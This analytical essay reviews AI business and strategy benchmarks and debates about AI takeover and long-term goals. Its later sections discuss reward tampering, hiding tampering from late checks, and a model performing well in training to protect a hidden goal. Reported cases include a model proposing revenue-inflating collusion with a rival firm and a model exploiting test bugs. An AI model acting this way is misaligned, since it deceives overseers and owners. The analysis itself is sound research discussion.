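Only three of the 12 models in YC-Bench reliably ended the year with more than they started with: Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4, which each averaged over $1 million. Two more made a profit on average. The other seven finished below $200,000, and several of them went bankrupt in at least one run. In CoffeeBench, GPT-6 Astra came second with $14,369. No model ranked below it earned more than about $5,600, and three earned less than the simple script.

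GPT-5.5 did best of the models in RetailBench but still lost money, starting with a budget of 30,000 and ending with a net worth of 24,351. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also kept its store open for all 180 days, but ended with 10,121. The other five models' stores closed after 58 to 130 days. Rent over the full period came to 108,000. Assuming the store started with only its budget, GPT-5.5 earned about 102,000 before rent and the script about 210,000, so a manager that earned half as much as the script before rent could still lose money.

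In FM-Bench, all 15 models reached the end of the 20 years, although a fired manager could restart up to three times at a penalty. The best one scored 95% as many points as the script that could see hidden information. This sounds closer than it is, because the score is logarithmic. For a club that finishes with positive totals, it is

18 ln(1 + H/60) + 10 ln(1 + V/40) + 6 ln(1 + M/80)

Here H is points for league titles and high finishes, V is the increase in the club's net worth after inflation, and M is the value of its players, with V and M in millions. The script scored 4.6 points more than Claude Fable 5. If the whole gap came from net worth, the script would have added nearly 60% more value to the club, since e^0.46 is about 1.58. The script is not perfect, so better play may be possible.

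### Losing track of the business

*AutoVend* (2026), another simulation of a vending business, points out that final results show little about why agents succeed or fail. A company can go bankrupt because its manager had a bad plan, forgot the plan or never carried it out.

Early models often lost track of what was happening. Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) tested models on running a single simulated vending machine. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ordered stock sensibly and worked out that sales were higher at weekends. In its shortest run, the same model failed to stock the machine, tried to contact a support team that didn't exist and announced that it was closing the business. When the simulation kept charging fees, the model sent emergency emails about them. He et al. report that every model in *Vending-Bench* fell into loops of this kind and rarely recovered.

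Later models did better. Vending-Bench 2 extends the exercise to a simulated year, which the model starts with $500. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had finished with about $8,000, roughly $3,000 more than Claude Opus 4.5. Both models are now several generations old.

Newer simulations are designed to test memory. In YC-Bench, the model sees only its last 20 turns and any notes it has kept. Using the notes was the strongest predictor of success. FM-Bench begins a new conversation at each of its 340 to 400 decision points, so a model's plans carry over only if it has written them in a notebook.

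Wang and colleagues measured how similar each model's notebook was from one season to the next, where 1 means no change and 0 means a complete rewrite. They identify failures towards both ends of the scale. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.91 because it kept adding to old notes, which made the current situation hard to find. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.20 because it rewrote almost everything, so its plans didn't last. The winner scored 0.39. But GPT-5.6 Sol came fourth out of 15, and Claude Haiku 4.5 came last with an intermediate score of 0.31, so poor note-taking can't explain much of the difference between models in this game.

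### Poor decisions with good information

CivBench separates strategy from execution most clearly. The language model chooses whether to pursue victory through conquest, science, culture or diplomacy. It also picks technologies and policies, and sets 34 priorities, such as how much weight to give expansion. The game's own AI then moves the armies and builds the cities. The same AI carries out the decisions of the rule-based strategist used for comparison, so any difference in results should come from the strategy.

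None of the language models consistently beat the rule-based strategist. Chen and colleagues gave each player an Elo rating, as in chess, with the rule-based strategist at 1500. Kimi K2.5 reached 1503, and three other models came within ten points of 1500. A player that kept its priorities fixed and chose technologies and policies at random got 1339. Good strategy clearly helps in this game, but on the usual Elo scale that gap means a player with almost no strategy would still finish ahead of the rule-based strategist about 28% of the time.

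Most language models changed their route to victory two to six times a game, usually when their chances were already low. The rule-based strategist changed about 20 times. Giving the models a summary prepared by a weaker AI raised Kimi K2.5's rating by 67 points and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 99, so some of what looks like strategic skill may depend on how the models receive information.

In the business simulations, models often had the evidence they needed but drew the wrong conclusion. In RetailBench, GPT-5.5 looked up all the important information before 97% of its orders and price changes, yet its prices were still about 18% away from the estimated best prices. Supplier prices were easy to see, but models could judge a supplier's quality only from customer reviews and returned goods. Across all seven models, 56% of orders went to the cheapest supplier and 22% to the best one.

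Trap clients caused 47% of bankruptcies in YC-Bench. Half of the models accepted these clients' contracts more often than random choice would have. In about two-thirds of the runs, the notes never included a list of clients to avoid. The best models picked one or two reliable clients early and kept working for them, which reduced the work per job by up to half. These models were pulling ahead by about the sixtieth day.

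Frequent feedback didn't always help. In FM-Bench, a script that knows the hidden prices needs one bid per signing. The typical model needed 30, and the best needed nine. None of the models learned where sellers' limits lay, despite hundreds of rejections over 20 simulated years. Feedback is scarce in real strategy, but scarcity can't explain this failure because the rejections arrived quickly. One possible reason is that a model's parameters don't change during the game, so it can learn only by drawing conclusions from its notes and records.

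### Plans that models wrote and didn't follow

Sometimes a model chose a sensible policy and then didn't follow it. In one FM-Bench game, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote in year 10 that it should spend its idle cash on better players, and in year 19 that it should turn its reserves into young players. It finished with about 2.1 billion unspent, although the rules count most of a reserve that large at a heavy discount.

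In the supermarket, the models had a more mundane problem of execution. They dealt with between one and eight products a day, while the script dealt with 38. More than 30 different products could sell in a day, so the models left most of them unattended. They missed between 33% and 88% of the products that were selling fast or running out, so the store could decline even if none of their decisions was wrong.

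Wang and colleagues also looked for habits associated with high scores. Better models tended to cut back on slow investments as the final season approached (a rank correlation of −0.58 between late investment and score), keep less cash idle (−0.50) and renew contracts earlier (+0.45). With only 15 models, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.52 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level. Only the correlation for late investment meets that threshold, and it would not remain significant after a strict correction for testing six habits. The habits make sense as good management, but the evidence that they distinguish better models from worse ones is weak.

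### Rankings on short tasks and long ones

The models that lead on short tasks often don't lead on strategic ones, which suggests that strategic skill doesn't come automatically with skill at short tasks. In YC-Bench, He and colleagues found large gaps between models that score similarly on standard benchmarks. In CoffeeBench, Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned nearly three times as much as the larger Claude Opus 5.5, which cost almost four times as much to run. In FM-Bench, the open model Kimi K2.6 came second and Claude Opus 4.8 came twelfth. Size, price and token use did not predict a model's place.

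But size and price are not the same as skill at short tasks. Of these studies, the battery experiment makes the most direct comparison, and its results showed a positive relationship over most of the range before it reversed. Chance also changes rankings when strong models score close together. The second, third and fourth models in FM-Bench were within about two points of each other, while four models' scores each varied by more than 20 points between runs. Luck over three runs could also easily produce the difference between Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in CoffeeBench.

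Early results in the football game were weak predictors of later ones. In one of the three runs, the correlation between the models' interim and final rankings was only 0.19 after five years, rising to 0.78 after 15. DeepSeek V4 Pro led after both five and ten years but finished twelfth, while Claude Fable 5, the eventual winner, was fifth after five years. This fits Barak and Edelman's view that interim results are a poor guide to long-term strategies, although the evidence comes from a single run and the score gives extra weight to the club's value at the end.

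*FromPitch2Board* (2026) describes a test that could examine more carefully whether the ranking changes because of the horizon or because the tasks differ. It uses another football simulation and varies the length from one to ten seasons while keeping the game the same.

### Rivals that react

Most rivals in these simulations are scripts that hardly adapt, so Wang and colleagues also put all 15 models into one league, where they bid against each other for the same players. Claude Fable 5 won again, but its score fell from 90.9 to 76.3. Kimi K2.6 dropped from second place to ninth, and DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from ninth to third. The rank correlation between the two settings was 0.58 across all 15 models.

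Ten models won the league title at least once, and the reigning champion kept it in only two of 19 seasons. Against scripted rivals, by contrast, the four best runs each ended with a string of consecutive titles. A clever strategy helped much less once other clubs could outbid the club using it. This is the situation premise 5 describes, in which people facing a strategic AI have capable AI systems of their own. However, this is only one game, and the best model still finished well ahead, by almost 14 points.

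AI systems running different firms can also cooperate in ways the firms' owners wouldn't want. Sugiura and colleagues gave both coffee roasters a revenue target. GPT-6 Astra proposed that the two firms sell goods back and forth at inflated prices, so that both could report higher revenue without selling more coffee to anyone else. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every such proposal, but other models often accepted. Human managers under similar pressure have committed the same fraud. This is an example of Goodhart's law, so a high score in such a simulation isn't always evidence of a good strategy.

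### Real shops and real money

A few experiments have used real businesses. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, began Project Vend with a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message, while people stocked the shelves. In about a month, the shop's net worth fell from roughly $1,000 to under $800. The model sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked and at one point told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

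In a second phase later that year, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. It also gave the model better tools for tracking stock and costs, and made it check prices and delivery times before promising anything. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the shop expanded to New York and London. Adding a second AI as chief executive helped little. Because Anthropic changed the models, tools and procedures together, the improvement can't be credited to the newer models alone. The shop remained easy to exploit. When journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* tried a version in their newsroom, they talked it into giving goods away, and it lost more than $1,000.

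Trading contests involve no physical work, so people have less to do. In Alpha Arena, which the company Nof1 ran in autumn 2025, six models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency contracts for about two weeks. Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and DeepSeek V3.1 about 5%. The other four lost roughly 30% to 60%, with GPT-5 losing the most. The losses are a warning about how the models handle risk, but the ranking is very weak evidence of their relative skill, because two weeks of trading with borrowed money in a volatile market depends heavily on luck and each model had only one account.

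These experiments are more realistic than any simulation, but they provide less evidence about long-horizon strategy. A shopkeeper who prices a drink below cost can see the loss the same week. Nobody asked the models to decide whether the shop should exist in five years, and competitors had no reason to respond to the shop.

### What a simulated year leaves out

Every simulation here has written rules, which is why a script with access to them can do so well. The football game's programmers allowed for everything that can happen in year 15, whereas a real club might face a new competition or an owner who goes to prison. Failure in a simulation is therefore more informative than success, because a manager who can't run a supermarket for 180 days under stable rules seems unlikely to do better when conditions are less predictable.

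We also know little about how well people would do. The battery experiment has a large group of students, but they played at home, outside the researchers' control. Six people who had never played the football game tried it, and the board permanently fired four of them about halfway through. The best finished with 74.6 points after ten hours of play, below 12 of the 15 models and about level with a thirteenth. The other simulations' main results compare models only with scripts, starting capital or each other. An experienced shop manager might do far better than GPT-5.5 in RetailBench, or might find the interface just as hard to use.

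RetailBench may overstate its models' performance because it reports only the best run for each. Developers replace models within months, so much of this evidence concerns systems that people no longer use. The battery results on GPT-5 may not apply to GPT-6 Astra, and CivBench tested no model from the generation that leads CoffeeBench.

Even so, the results rule out the strongest version of premise 3, in which skill at checkable tasks contributes nothing to strategy. As far as the published account shows, no one trained the models specifically for the football game, yet 14 of the 15 scored at least four times as much as a disciplined hand-written script, and most beat every human novice. The results are compatible with a weaker version, in which general ability is an unreliable guide to strategic ability, and a model that leads on science or coding can be mediocre at running a company. No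 one knows how far that gap would widen over real years, because no AI system has run a real business for long enough to tell.

Organisations may hand decisions to AI before better evidence is available. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to the journal issue that contains the battery study, predicts that AI will enter strategy where its performance is easiest to measure rather than where the required reasoning is deepest. If so, managers would let AI set prices or choose suppliers well before they let it decide which business to be in.

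## Strategy that does not rest on long-range prediction

A company that sets its prices and picks its suppliers well every week could prosper for ten years, even if nobody there can predict the tenth year. If so, the argument's fourth premise, that good strategy depends on long-range prediction, is at least too broad. A planner can do well over a long period without foreseeing it. It can replan, keep options open, choose plans that hold up in many possible futures, or shape events, but each of these works only under certain conditions.

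### Replanning

Suppose that wind and currents push a ship about 1 km off course every hour, in random directions. If nobody corrects the course, the typical error grows with the square root of time and reaches 20 km after 400 hours. If the crew checks the position every hour and steers back, the error stays at about 1 km however long the voyage lasts, and the crew doesn't need to forecast the ship's drift 400 hours ahead.

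One engineering version of this approach is called model predictive control. The controller plans over a short window, takes only the first step, measures what happened and plans again. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) applies this method to a chaotic model by Lorenz, whose path switches unpredictably between two loops shaped like a butterfly's wings. The controller kept the path within one of the loops by using many slightly different short forecasts.

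Replanning still requires a way to judge the position at the end of each short plan. A chess engine stops looking ahead at some point and scores the board it has reached, and AlphaZero learned to score boards from millions of finished games. A company that replans every quarter and scores itself by profit will reject any investment that takes three years to pay off. The more advanced language models in the battery simulation replanned every year and still neglected the newer technology.

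The score therefore still depends on some long-range judgement, but that judgement can be much cruder than a forecast. A manager can know that loyal customers and skilled staff are usually worth having in five years without knowing what the company will be selling by then.

### Keeping options open

Suppose a company can build a factory for $100 million now or wait a year. The factory will turn out to be worth either $150 million or $60 million, with equal probability, and in a year the company will know which. Ignoring interest, the average gains in millions of dollars are

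build now: 0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × 60 − 100 = 5

wait: 0.5 × (150 − 100) + 0.5 × 0 = 25

The company gains $20 million more on average by waiting, even though its forecast is no better than that of a company that builds immediately. If the two possible values are further apart, at $190 million and $20 million, building now still gains $5 million on average, but waiting gains $45 million. Flexibility is worth more when the future is harder to predict, which is the opposite of what we would expect if good strategy were mostly good forecasting.

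Cash, spare capacity and a good reputation work similarly, because they are useful in most futures and their owner can decide later how to use them. They also have drawbacks, since idle money, for example, earns little.

A competitor can also reduce the value of waiting. If the competitor has a probability r of taking the whole market during the year, waiting is worth only 25 × (1 − r), so building now is better once r is above 80%. The company then has to predict what the competitor will do, but only over the next year.

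### Plans that do tolerably in most futures

Analysts can also give up on finding the best plan for the most likely future, and look for a plan that does reasonably well in nearly all plausible ones. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, call this robust decision making. A computer generates hundreds to millions of futures, and the analysts compare strategies by their regret in each one:

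regret = result of the best available strategy in that future − result of this strategy

Their worked example models economic growth and pollution over the 21st century in a rich North and a poorer South. The model is deliberately simple, with 43 adjustable inputs. Pollution does no lasting damage until it crosses a threshold that nobody can observe in advance. The strategies are near-term policies to reduce pollution per unit of economic output. Four measures of human welfare reflect what different people might care about.

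Lempert and colleagues began with 16 fixed strategies that sped up the reduction by a set amount in each region. Each one failed badly on at least one measure across a wide range of futures. An aggressive policy wasted money in futures where the problem would have largely gone away without it, and a mild one did too little when the economy grew much faster than its pollution per unit of output fell.

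They then tried strategies that set a target for 2010 and adjusted policy every year to reach it. These did better but could ruin the South's economy if cleaner production turned out to be very expensive. They finally settled on a strategy called Safety Valve, which sets the same kind of target but relaxes it whenever the cost exceeds 1% of a region's output. Its regret was high in only 51 of 2,278 futures.

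Those 51 futures are about 2% of the sample, but this doesn't mean that the strategy has a 2% chance of failing, because the sample depends on the ranges the analysts chose for the inputs. Lempert and colleagues therefore calculated how likely the bad futures would have to be before another strategy became the better choice. If each bad future is φ (phi) times as likely as each of the others, the expected regret is

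(2,227 × Eₛ + φ × 51 × E_f) / (2,227 + φ × 51)

Here Eₛ is a strategy's average regret in the 2,227 futures where Safety Valve does well, and E_f is its average regret in the other 51. Safety Valve remained the better choice until φ was nearly 10, at which point the 51 futures together have a probability of almost 19%. The people making the decision only have to judge whether that probability is too high, which is difficult but much easier than forecasting the century.

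A plan can only be robust to futures that someone has put into the model. When Lempert and colleagues allowed for an unexpected technological breakthrough, the break-even value of φ fell to about five, or a probability of roughly 12%. In the worst future for Safety Valve, pollution causes waves of epidemics in the South, and even the best alternative ends badly because the model contains no public health policy that could help. The study was meant to demonstrate a method and makes no recommendations about real environmental policy.

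Robust plans have another weakness in competition. If 100 companies each bet everything on a different future, one of them will probably do better than a company that prepared for all of them. An enemy can also look for the futures in which a plan fails and try to bring them about, so those futures may be far more likely than a neutral sample suggests. This matters for work such as Lempert, Warren and colleagues' *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (2016), which used the method to choose a mix of munitions.

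### Shaping events

Some actions reduce the need for prediction by narrowing the range of things that can happen. A farmer with irrigation has less need for a rain forecast. A company can sign a ten-year supply contract instead of predicting the price of steel, and a government can try to deter an attack instead of predicting when one will come.

Lempert and colleagues suggest that people may have the most influence over the periods "where our gaze is most dim". They give two historical examples. American subsidies for transcontinental railways in the 1860s were meant to create a continent-wide economy, and over the following decades they did. The Western policy of containing Soviet expansion until the Soviet system collapsed from its own contradictions took about 40 years to succeed. Two successes picked in hindsight are weak evidence, and Lempert and colleagues credit luck for part of the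 second. But nobody in the 1940s had to predict the events of 1989 for containment to work, and governments often changed how they carried it out.

### Steering a chaotic system

The clearest theoretical case comes from physics. In *Controlling Chaos* (1990), Ott, Grebogi and Yorke showed that small, frequent corrections can keep a chaotic system on a chosen path, even though nobody could predict its uncorrected behaviour far ahead.

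A chaotic system typically has infinitely many repeating paths that it passes close to but never stays on, because they are all unstable. The controller picks one of these paths, preferably one on which the system performs well. It waits until the system comes close, then makes a small adjustment every cycle.

A version with a single variable shows how the adjustment works. Let x be the distance from the chosen path, and suppose that it doubles every cycle. The controller can move the path's balance point by a small amount u, and the distance doubles from wherever that point is:

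next x = u + 2(x − u) = 2x − u

Setting u = 2x brings the system back to zero. If x is 0.01, the controller moves the balance point to 0.02, which leaves the system 0.01 short of it. The same instability that would have carried the system away from zero then doubles this gap to 0.02, which puts the system at zero.

Without corrections, a distance of 0.01 would grow to about 10 after ten doublings, but the corrections leave only the newest disturbance after each cycle. The controller predicts only one cycle ahead each time, so it makes no difference whether it has to keep the system on course for ten cycles or ten million. Ott and colleagues describe chaos as a possible advantage, because tiny adjustments can move a chaotic system between very different paths but hardly change a stable one. Experimenters soon made the method work on a physical system.

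The method needs a good model of the system only near the chosen path. Ott and colleagues' controller can get this model from measurements, without the system's equations. The model doesn't have to be exact. If the distance grows by a factor of g each cycle but the controller is set for a factor of two, the correction leaves (2 − g)x. The distance still shrinks as long as g is between 1 and 3. If g is 3.5, the distance grows by half each cycle even with the correction.

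Observation and action also have to be fast. *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) deals with systems that change as quickly as anyone can measure and adjust them. The solution is to calculate each correction one or more cycles in advance. This leaves time to make the correction, but a measurement error in the example above doubles with each cycle of delay. A company that may not notice a competitor's secret project for two years faces a much harder problem of the same kind.

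The controller may have to wait a long time before it can begin. Ott and colleagues derived how the average wait depends on the largest adjustment allowed. In their numerical example, a limit ten times smaller makes the wait roughly 15 times longer. A rare, large disturbance can also knock the system off the path, and the controller must then wait again.

A random disturbance is only sometimes large, but an opponent can push at the worst moment. In the example, a rival who could move the balance point just as far, and who acted second, could cancel every correction. Control can still work against some opposition, however. *Partial control of chaos* (2018) describes a method that aims only to keep a system out of a bad region, not on an exact path. In a version of Lorenz's model, corrections of at most 0.055 were enough against disturbances of up to 0.080. The method allows for the worst disturbance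 within the limit, so it would also work against an opponent who could push no harder than that, but not against one who could push harder or change how the system works.

Work on storms shows that moving from simple models to the weather is difficult. In *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) simulated a tropical cyclone and tried to weaken it over 72 hours. Every hour, their controller made a one-hour forecast from imperfect observations and removed water vapour near the sea surface in selected places. The storm weakened in five of the six settings, all but the one that restricted the interventions most. The area treated at any one time could be below 1,000 square kilometres, whereas an earlier study of cooling the ocean found that about 100,000 would be needed.

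This test is more realistic than most, but the controller used the same weather model that generated the storm, so its only errors came from the observations. The interventions were also large, equivalent to cutting evaporation in the treated areas by 25–50%, and Sawada and colleagues don't claim that anyone could carry them out. Attempts between 1962 and 1981 to weaken real hurricanes with silver iodide produced no confirmed effect.

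A controller may not have to act all the time. *Closed-loop adaptive control of extreme events in a turbulent flow* (Farazmand and Sapsis, 2019) describes a controller for a simulated turbulent flow that switched on only when a short-range forecast predicted an imminent extreme event. The flow remained chaotic, and only the extremes changed. A bank that can't predict the economy might avoid failure by reacting quickly to the first signs of a panic, if those signs come early enough.

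The physics examples show that people can sometimes control a system they cannot predict. They do not prove that anyone can steer a market or an alliance, because nobody has a local model of either that is as good as the models in those examples.

### A thousand small advantages

Good short-range decisions can also add up without any control over events. Consider a bettor who wins 55% of the time at even odds and stakes 10% of current capital on each bet. One bet increases the capital by 1% on average, and even after 100 bets the bettor has a roughly 31% chance of being behind. But after 1,000 independent bets, the median bettor has won 550 and lost 450, and the starting capital has been multiplied by

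1.1^550 × 0.9^450 ≈ 150

About 6% of such bettors would still have less than they started with. By the earlier calculation, an observer would need about 780 outcomes to recognise the advantage. By then, the median bettor would have about 50 times the starting capital.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions. If no bet may be larger than the first, each bet adds at most 1% of the starting capital on average, so 1,000 bets multiply that capital by at most 11 on average. Without the limit, the average multiple would be about 21,000, far above the median because a few bettors get extremely lucky. Companies face similar limits, since a shop that doubles its stock doesn't double its number of customers. Bettors can also stake too much. At 20% of current capital per bet, the median bettor ends up with 13% less than at the start, despite being right just as often.

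Errors may also have a common cause. Suppose the bets come in groups of ten that all win or all lose together. To risk only 10% of the capital at once, the bettor can stake just 1% on each bet. The 1,000 bets are then equivalent to only 100 independent ones, and the median bettor finishes with 1.65 times the starting capital instead of 150 times. A company whose products all depend on the same assumption about interest rates is in a similar position.

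Rivals who adapt can be even more damaging. Suppose they copy the bettor's method, so that the advantage over 50% halves every 100 bets. A bettor who notices and reduces the stakes accordingly ends up with about 1.4 times the starting capital, while one who keeps staking 10% loses about 97% of it. In a competitive market, finding new advantages and recognising when old ones have gone may therefore matter more than starting with a large one.

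Finally, suppose that each bet carries a 0.1% risk of losing everything permanently, which is easy to overlook in any single decision. Only 37% of bettors survive 1,000 bets, so the median result is zero.

### Decisions that still need a long view

These methods all depend on being able to correct, repeat or postpone decisions. A nuclear power station takes years to build and should run for decades, so its owner has to estimate electricity demand long before the station produces anything. Splitting the investment into stages helps, but an unfinished station produces no electricity. The owner doesn't need to predict everything, though, and a useful long-range forecast may exist if the important quantity changes slowly, as population does.

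Alliances are harder because part of their value comes from giving up flexibility. A country that reconsiders its commitments every month is of little use to an ally preparing for a war that may come in ten years. A government choosing an ally therefore has to judge whether that country will still be strong and willing to help when needed, and the country may have good reasons to hide its intentions. The government can start with limited cooperation and see how its partner behaves, but good behaviour in small matters may be weak evidence of how the partner would act in a war.

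Small advantages don't add up in one-off gambles, such as starting a war or betting a company on a merger. A strategist with a 55% chance of success could easily fail and may not get another attempt. This is where better foresight would be most valuable and premise 4 is most convincing. But a good strategist can often avoid such gambles by keeping reserves or by settling a dispute while it is still small.

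## What the limits imply for the strategic advantage of advanced AI

An AI system that tried to take control from people would be taking a one-off gamble of this kind, and it might not need an exceptional plan to win. According to the argument's fifth premise, the people facing a strategic AI will have strong short-horizon AI to help them. The strategic AI would then need an advantage over people and their tools combined.

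Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let one actor dominate all others. He distinguishes this from "strategizing", the ability to make long-term plans to achieve distant goals. A weapon that nobody can match could give even a mediocre strategist a decisive strategic advantage, and brilliant strategizing would not provide one without money, computers or allies. The limits of prediction restrict what strategizing can achieve much more than they restrict the other superpowers on Bostrom's list, such as hacking, technology research, social manipulation and intelligence amplification (improving AI systems). Barak and Edelman doubt that a single AI could dominate through these other superpowers, mainly because everyone else would have similar technology, so premise 5 matters a lot.

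### A firm with a human chief executive against a firm run by AI

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive who has AI engineers and advisers, and one run entirely by AI. In the human-led firm, an AI adviser can simulate the effects of possible decisions and recommend one, but it has to explain how that decision would improve something people can measure, such as revenue. A human then decides and judges the results, whereas the other firm's AI chief executive can follow strategies that nobody can check.

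Barak and Edelman expect the AI-run firm to have at most a small advantage. Edelman added in the comments that even if cleverer chief executives run companies better, good short-term AI tools might fully offset that advantage.

One reader in the Barak and Edelman thread asked how easily a human with an AI adviser turns into an AI "with a human peripheral". If the adviser is right more often than the chief executive, overruling it usually costs money, and a chief executive who notices this will stop doing it. The human-led firm would then stay competitive only because the AI was in effect leading it. Another reader thought human leadership would remain an advantage because others would trust the firm more. Barak similarly expects people to keep AI out of positions of power unless it is better by a huge margin. Kosoy replied that an AI could use a human as a front, and that many people would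 volunteer if the job brought wealth and status.

Speed could matter more than judgement. Suppose that human decisions take up 5% of the time a project needs, and AI does the other 95% of the work s times as fast as people did. The human-led firm then finishes the project faster by a factor of

1 / (0.05 + 0.95/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and here the factor cannot exceed 20. The AI-run firm also speeds up the decisions, so it gets the full factor of s.

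| Speed of AI compared with people | Human-led firm | AI-run firm | Lead of the AI-run firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.9 times faster | 10 times faster | 1.45 times |
| 100 times | 17 times faster | 100 times faster | 5.95 times |
| 1,000 times | 20 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 51 times |

The table includes no other delays. Now suppose that 30% of the project's time is spent on things neither firm can speed up, such as waiting for concrete to set or for customers to decide. Even if AI works 1,000 times as fast as people, the human-led firm becomes 2.9 times faster and the AI-run firm 3.3 times faster, a lead of only 17%. Reeves argues in AGI Friday that an AI that exists on the internet could act in the physical world by hiring people, as any business can. But those people would work at human speed.

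The AI-run firm might also win without better strategy. Overcoming Bias' *Reply to Christiano on AI Risk* discusses a scenario by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, in which reinforcement learning trains an autonomous organisation to maximise its profit. It outcompetes human organisations partly by selling cheaper products, but also by influencing government policy and extorting and manipulating others. Its shareholders may benefit as long as they keep control of its computers or its reward signal. A human-led competitor with the same AI tools could probably match its low prices but might be unwilling to use extortion.

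### Does powerful AI need long-term goals?

Barak and Edelman mostly dispute the second of the two hypotheses behind the loss-of-control scenario, which is that in several key domains *only* AI with long-term goals will be powerful. If they are right, people can rely on AI with short-term goals and still compete.

Under the hypothesis they reject, long-term AI would completely dominate other AI. One commenter objected that almost everyone might adopt long-term AI even if its advantage were much smaller, such as the equivalent of 50% more computing power. People could agree to avoid it because it is more dangerous, but the commenter wasn't sure they would. So even a small advantage could eventually leave people without the separate short-term systems that premise 5 relies on.

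Barak and Edelman suggest that researchers could take a powerful long-term system apart and reuse the modules that do short-term work. They mention that parts of AlphaZero inspired improvements to Stockfish, a chess engine that was not trained by reinforcement learning. Christiano did not find this example convincing, and borrowing an idea from a system is much easier than extracting a working part. Edelman agreed that extraction is more likely than not to be extremely hard. Barak replied that extraction may be unnecessary, because developers would probably train systems with short-term goals from the start.

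Barak and Edelman also argue that checking an answer is easier than finding it. Discovering quantum mechanics took several scientific revolutions, but lecturers now teach it to undergraduates. People might therefore be able to check an AI's reasoning even when they could not have produced it. Checking works well for proofs and many programs, but less well for strategy, because by their definition nobody can assess a long-term strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out.

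It can also be hard to say which systems have short-term goals. *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* describes a spectrum of systems that keep a room at 68 degrees. The spectrum starts with a thermostat and, much further along, includes a system that upgrades the house, buys research, influences the culture and builds a mining empire for the same purpose. A capable enough system could use very long plans to pursue even a goal that sounds short-term, such as keeping a room warm.

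Barak and Edelman expect training to prevent such plans if it rewards each task separately. Their example is an AI programmer that also writes the tests for its own future work. Suppose that writing one faulty test costs it 1 point on today's task and gains it 0.2 points on each of the next 20 tasks. The total gain is

20 × 0.2 − 1 = 3

An AI trained to maximise its total score across tasks would learn to write the faulty test. If training rewards each task separately, the AI has no incentive to write the faulty test, because doing so only loses it a point.

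They found the same pattern in GPT-3, an early language model trained to predict the next word. A text that repeats "blah" forever is easy to predict after about ten repetitions. A model that maximised its total accuracy over a long text might start writing "blah" to make the rest easier to predict, but GPT-3 didn't.

### How long-term goals could arise anyway

In a comment on the essay, Christiano mainly objected that an AI could acquire long-term goals without being especially good at long-range planning, and without anyone wanting it to have them.

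A company that uses AI to write software can have reviewers read the code and the AI's explanation, or it can run the code and reward the AI if the logs and the first users' reports look good. Running the code is usually a much better test, so competition pushes companies towards it. But the AI can also earn the reward by tampering with the logs or misleading the users. Christiano's "wild" guess was a 40% chance that this kind of tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the techniques of 2022. METR has since caught GPT-5.6 Sol exploiting bugs in its test environment.

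Small cases of tampering didn't worry Christiano much. He worried more that if a company discovered tampering weeks later, it would be tempted to label it as bad behaviour and train the AI to avoid it. The AI may learn not to tamper, or it may learn to tamper only in ways that nobody will discover later. Hiding tampering this way requires the AI to take account of what happens weeks after the task, so the company would have accidentally given it a longer-term goal.

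Christiano gives the example of a population in which 5% of AI systems have long-term goals and 95% have short-term ones, and the short-term systems tamper whenever it benefits them immediately. Suppose that each round of late checks removes half of the short-term systems and none of the long-term ones. Long-term systems would then make up 63% of the population after five rounds and 98% after ten. If the population also contained honest systems, the checks would increase their share at the same rate. The result would then depend on how common honest systems and long-term systems each were at the start, which the checks can't reveal.

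Edelman doubted that AI systems could hide their tampering so well. He expected some of the damage to become visible, and compared using a misaligned AI to hiring a dishonest employee or allowing shoddy accounting. Companies take expensive steps to avoid both because they bear much of the harm themselves. Another commenter thought the overuse of antibiotics was a better comparison, because each company would do whatever made its own visible problem go away and society would bear most of the long-term risk. Edelman accepted that this would be convincing if outsiders bore nearly all the harm, but he suspected they wouldn't.

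Edelman is probably right that companies will act on cheating that costs them money. But Christiano expected that a company could quickly retrain a capable model to stop any misbehaviour common enough to affect profits, without solving the underlying problem. So the disagreement is about how retraining affects unnoticed cheating, and we can't resolve it using records of detected cheating.

Christiano also described a way for long-term goals to survive without any tampering. Suppose an AI happens to acquire a long-term goal during training and understands its situation. If it performs badly, training will change it, and probably its goal too, so whatever the goal is, the AI has a reason to perform well until it can pursue it safely. Good performance in training would then be very weak evidence of what the system will do later. Christiano called the idea speculative but plausible, and gave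 a 25% chance that it would become a serious issue soon enough to matter and would resist simple fixes.

In Edelman's view, training should tend to favour a system that has the intended short-term goal over one with a hidden goal. The first can improve through training on a huge number of examples, while the second has to work out how to perform well as a means to its hidden goal. He also pointed out that hidden goals would have to arise extremely consistently to refute the essay, because otherwise people would still have some powerful AI without them.

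An invented example shows how much this depends on what one is worried about. Suppose that each of ten leading AI systems has an independent 30% chance of acquiring a hidden long-term goal. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 97%

while the chance that all ten do is only about one in 170,000. So a dangerous system would very probably exist, and people would almost certainly have some loyal AI to use against it. But developers use similar methods, so the chances are not really independent. If the ten systems always turned out alike, both probabilities would be 30%. Christiano agreed that the situation is much better if hidden goals arise only sometimes, but warned that people may be unable to tell which systems have them.

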